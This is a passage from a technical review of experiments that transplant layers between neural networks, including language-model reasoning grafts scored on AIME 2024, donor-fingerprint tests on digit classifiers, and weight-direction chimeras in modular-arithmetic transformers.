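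How to read the sixth row depends on what the experimenter wants to know. The network does use the transplant, so someone trying to remove the behaviour should look there. But the donor doesn't explain why the trained network has the behaviour, since the controls have it too. Training may also tend to put this behaviour in the transplanted layer whatever the starting weights. Resetting the same layer in the trained untouched recipient would test this, because a transplant couldn't be the cause of a similar drop there.

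A transplant that does nothing at first but works after training is harder to interpret. Parra's single-layer transplants had almost no immediate effect, and Yad and Nabila's transplants between flies started close to chance. The donor's part may already work but be badly connected to the recipient, or it may only be a good starting point for learning the function. Training only a stitching layer, with the donor's weights frozen, can help distinguish the two. If the behaviour then appears in the real transplant but not in the sham, the donor's part probably contributed it, although the stitching layer can also repurpose information that the donor uses for something else.

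In practice, a function will often be partly kept in the transplant and partly absorbed by the recipient. The size of the extra drop then roughly indicates the share of each, but only if neither version of the function compensates for the loss of the other.

### Scoring higher without becoming more like the donor

All of these comparisons depend on the score $B$, and task accuracy is often a poor choice because many networks can learn to answer the same questions correctly in different ways. A recipient's accuracy can therefore rise even if it doesn't behave like the donor.

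Lee and colleagues used six language models trained to reason at length as donors, and versions of the same models tuned to follow instructions as recipients. From each donor into its recipient, they copied consecutive layers where reasoning training had most changed how the model's activations relate to one another. They trained nothing after the copy, so relearning can't explain any of their results.

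To measure similarity to the donor, they had it write solutions and compared how the models predicted each next word of them. KL divergence, a standard measure, gives the difference between two sets of predicted probabilities. The donor-trace score of a grafted model $G$, with donor $D$ and recipient $R$, is

$$1 - \frac{\sum \text{KL}(p_D \,\|\, p_G)}{\sum \text{KL}(p_D \,\|\, p_R)}$$

summed over all the words. It is 0 for the untouched recipient and 1 for a model that predicts exactly as the donor does. A negative score means that the graft moved the recipient's predictions further from the donor's.

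Their other measure, the generated-solution score, compares how probable each model's own text is under the donor and under the recipient, again on a scale where the recipient scores 0 and the donor 1. The table shows the results on AIME 2024, a set of 30 difficult competition problems. "Elsewhere" is the average for grafts of the same width that don't overlap the chosen layers.

| Recipient | Accuracy before and after (percent) | Donor-trace score | Elsewhere | Generated-solution score | Elsewhere |
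|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 26.7 → 35.8 | 0.13 | −0.03 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Qwen 7B | 11.9 → 17.5 | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.68 | 0.16 |
| Ministral 8B | 35.6 → 43.1 | −0.32 | −0.15 | 0.08 | 0.38 |
| Llama 8B | 5.0 → 3.1 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.14 | −0.07 |
| Qwen 14B | 14.2 → 19.4 | 0.35 | 0.06 | 0.28 | −0.01 |
| Ministral 14B | 48.1 → 47.5 | −0.15 | −0.25 | 0.30 | 0.08 |

Ministral 8B gained 7.5 points of accuracy, although by both scores it resembled its donor less than it did after grafts elsewhere. The graft even moved its predictions on the donor's solutions further from the donor's own. Llama 8B became more like its donor, but its accuracy fell slightly.

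A separate evaluation on the same problems also found a gain in Ministral 8B, from 36.1 to 43.1 percent, so the gain doesn't seem to be due to chance in sampling. Longer answers explain at most part of it, because the untouched model reached only 38 to 39 percent when Lee and colleagues forced it to keep writing.

The model's gain on AIME 2024 also didn't come from problems that only the donor usually solved, because there were none. The graft raised accuracy by 5.7 points on the 16 problems that both the donor and the recipient usually failed. The donor's layers seem to have helped the recipient use its own abilities, or to have combined with it to produce new ones.

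The low similarity may partly reflect how the donor was prompted. The prompt for the donor's solutions replaced the Ministral models' usual instruction to write a draft of their thinking first, so the scores may compare the recipient with a donor in an unusual mode. But Ministral 3B became more like its donor under the same conditions, so the prompt can't be the whole explanation.

Mistakes may be better evidence of a donor's influence than correct answers, because any network can learn correct answers from ordinary training data. Lee and colleagues looked for problems where the donor usually gave a particular wrong answer and the recipient usually gave a different answer. On AIME 2024, Qwen 7B gave the donor's wrong answer 2.1 percent of the time before the graft and 8.3 percent after. In the other five recipients, the rate rose by less than three points or fell. The Qwen 7B figure comes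 from only eight problems, but the approach should work well after further training, when correct answers no longer distinguish the networks.

Similarity scores need the same controls as accuracy, though, because training on text written by the donor can make any network more like it.

### A proposal to track the donor's fingerprint

Truong and Phan (2026), in *Beyond Coordinate Gauge*, propose tracking a pattern that identifies a particular donor. They distinguish three claims about it. The pattern is detectable if someone with access to both networks can recognise it. It is transplantable if it is still present after the move to another network. It is causally persistent if it continues to influence that network during further training. Truong and Phan tested only whether the pattern is detectable.

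They trained five networks on handwritten digits, with different random starts, until each class formed a tight cluster of activations. They then took each network's last layer, which turns 512 activations into ten class scores, and rotated it to fit the activations of another network. The fingerprint records the average scores for each kind of digit. If $L_i$ is the list of ten scores for picture $i$ and $\bar L_i$ is their mean, the row for digit $c$ is

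$$M_c = \text{average of } (L_i - \bar L_i) \text{ over all pictures of } c$$

and the experimenters rescale the whole table to length 1. Two networks might both recognise every 7, for example, while one gives 9 a higher score than 1 and the other does the reverse.

Truong and Phan used the fingerprint from one set of pictures as a template and could identify the donor from different pictures in all 20 pairings of a donor and a recipient. A fingerprint made only of the accuracy for each digit identified the donor 25 percent of the time, no better than guessing. This is evidence against using accuracy to measure what came from the donor. Their test gave a p-value of 1/120, or 0.0083, the smallest it can give with five donors.

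The experiment they propose next has four steps:

1. Rotate the donor's last layer to fit the recipient and copy it in, keeping the scale of the weights under control.
2. Make sham transplants of similar size that carry nothing specific to the donor.
3. Resume training.
4. Measure the fingerprint at intervals, to see whether it persists, moves towards the recipient's own pattern or disappears.

They also recommend choosing the main measurement in advance. No published run of this experiment seems to exist.

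The design deals well with relearning. Pictures of digits contain no information about which of five networks was the donor, so a recipient can learn the donor's fingerprint from them only by coincidence, and the controls would show how often that happens. The untouched recipient is also needed because its own fingerprint will probably change during the extra training.

But the fingerprint is faint. On a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means unrelated, the wrong donor's template was only 0.006 to 0.011 further away than the right donor's. The margins became large only after Truong and Phan subtracted the average pattern of all the donors. Further training could easily change a network by more than the donors differ, so experimenters would have to set that average before training and leave it unchanged.

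The result also depends on which layers train. Suppose only the last layer trains, on squared error (which Truong and Phan used in the final phase) with weight decay added to the loss. The loss then has a single lowest point, and long enough training reaches it from any starting weights, so the donor's fingerprint must disappear, however strong it was at first. The fingerprint can last only if the earlier layers train too and adjust to the donor's layer. As in the two-weight model, the relative size of the layers would then affect which changes more, so controlling the scale is essential.

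### The nearest experiment

In *Cross-Trajectory Chimera Interventions Reveal Dissociable Roles of Weight Magnitude and Direction*, Truong (2026) combined two partly trained networks, continued training, and tested which of the two the combined network came to resemble. The networks were small transformers learning modular addition or multiplication. They first memorise their examples and only much later learn a general method. Networks with different random starts learn different versions of this method, which Truong identified by the frequencies in each network's embedding table.

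Truong treated all of a network's weights as a single vector $\theta = r u$, with length $r$ and direction $u$. A combined network has the length of one network and the direction of another. After further training, subtracting its similarity to the recipient's final frequencies from its similarity to the donor's shows which network it followed.

| Starting weights | Addition | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|
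| Recipient's direction, donor's length | −0.72 | −0.72 |
| Donor's direction, recipient's length | +0.48 | +0.73 |
| Random direction, as far from the recipient's as the donor's is | −0.03 | −0.05 |

The final network followed the direction in all 40 combinations. The random direction is a good sham control because it turns the weights through the same angle. It led to neither network's version. Truong also repeated the main comparisons with the optimiser started fresh, with the recipient's stored averages, and with the donor's. The mean scores changed by at most 0.08, so the optimiser's starting state mattered little here.

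But the second row isn't really a transplant into a recipient. A network with the donor's direction and the recipient's length has the weights

$$r_R\,u_D = \frac{r_R}{r_D}\,\theta_D$$

which is the whole donor multiplied by one number. The result shows that a partly trained network has already largely settled on its final version, and that rescaling doesn't change this. It doesn't show that a donor's layer would survive among another network's layers.

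Truong provides more relevant evidence by mixing the recipient's direction with the donor's. As the donor's share grew, the outcome switched abruptly from the recipient's version to the donor's. Across both tasks, recipients with large weights switched after about 24 to 44 percent of the turn towards the donor's direction, and those with small weights only after 64 to 89 percent. Truong concludes that a recipient with large weights, which is still far from the general method, is easier to overwrite. However, the pairs were chosen because their weights differed greatly in size, so the recipients that switched early had donors with small weights. Those donors were probably closer to the general method, which could explain the early switch equally well.

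Truong also tried the donor's direction in one group of layers at a time and reports that attention, MLP and output weights can each pull the network towards the donor. Replacing several groups together had a weaker effect than replacing the strongest group alone. Truong regards this as only suggestive because there were three pairs of networks per task.

The same networks give some idea of how long a fingerprint experiment should run. Their internal frequencies kept changing after their accuracy on new examples had jumped. Half of that remaining change took about 350 steps, and 90 percent took between 1,250 and 1,850. An experimenter who stopped as soon as accuracy levelled off would have measured the fingerprint while it was still changing.
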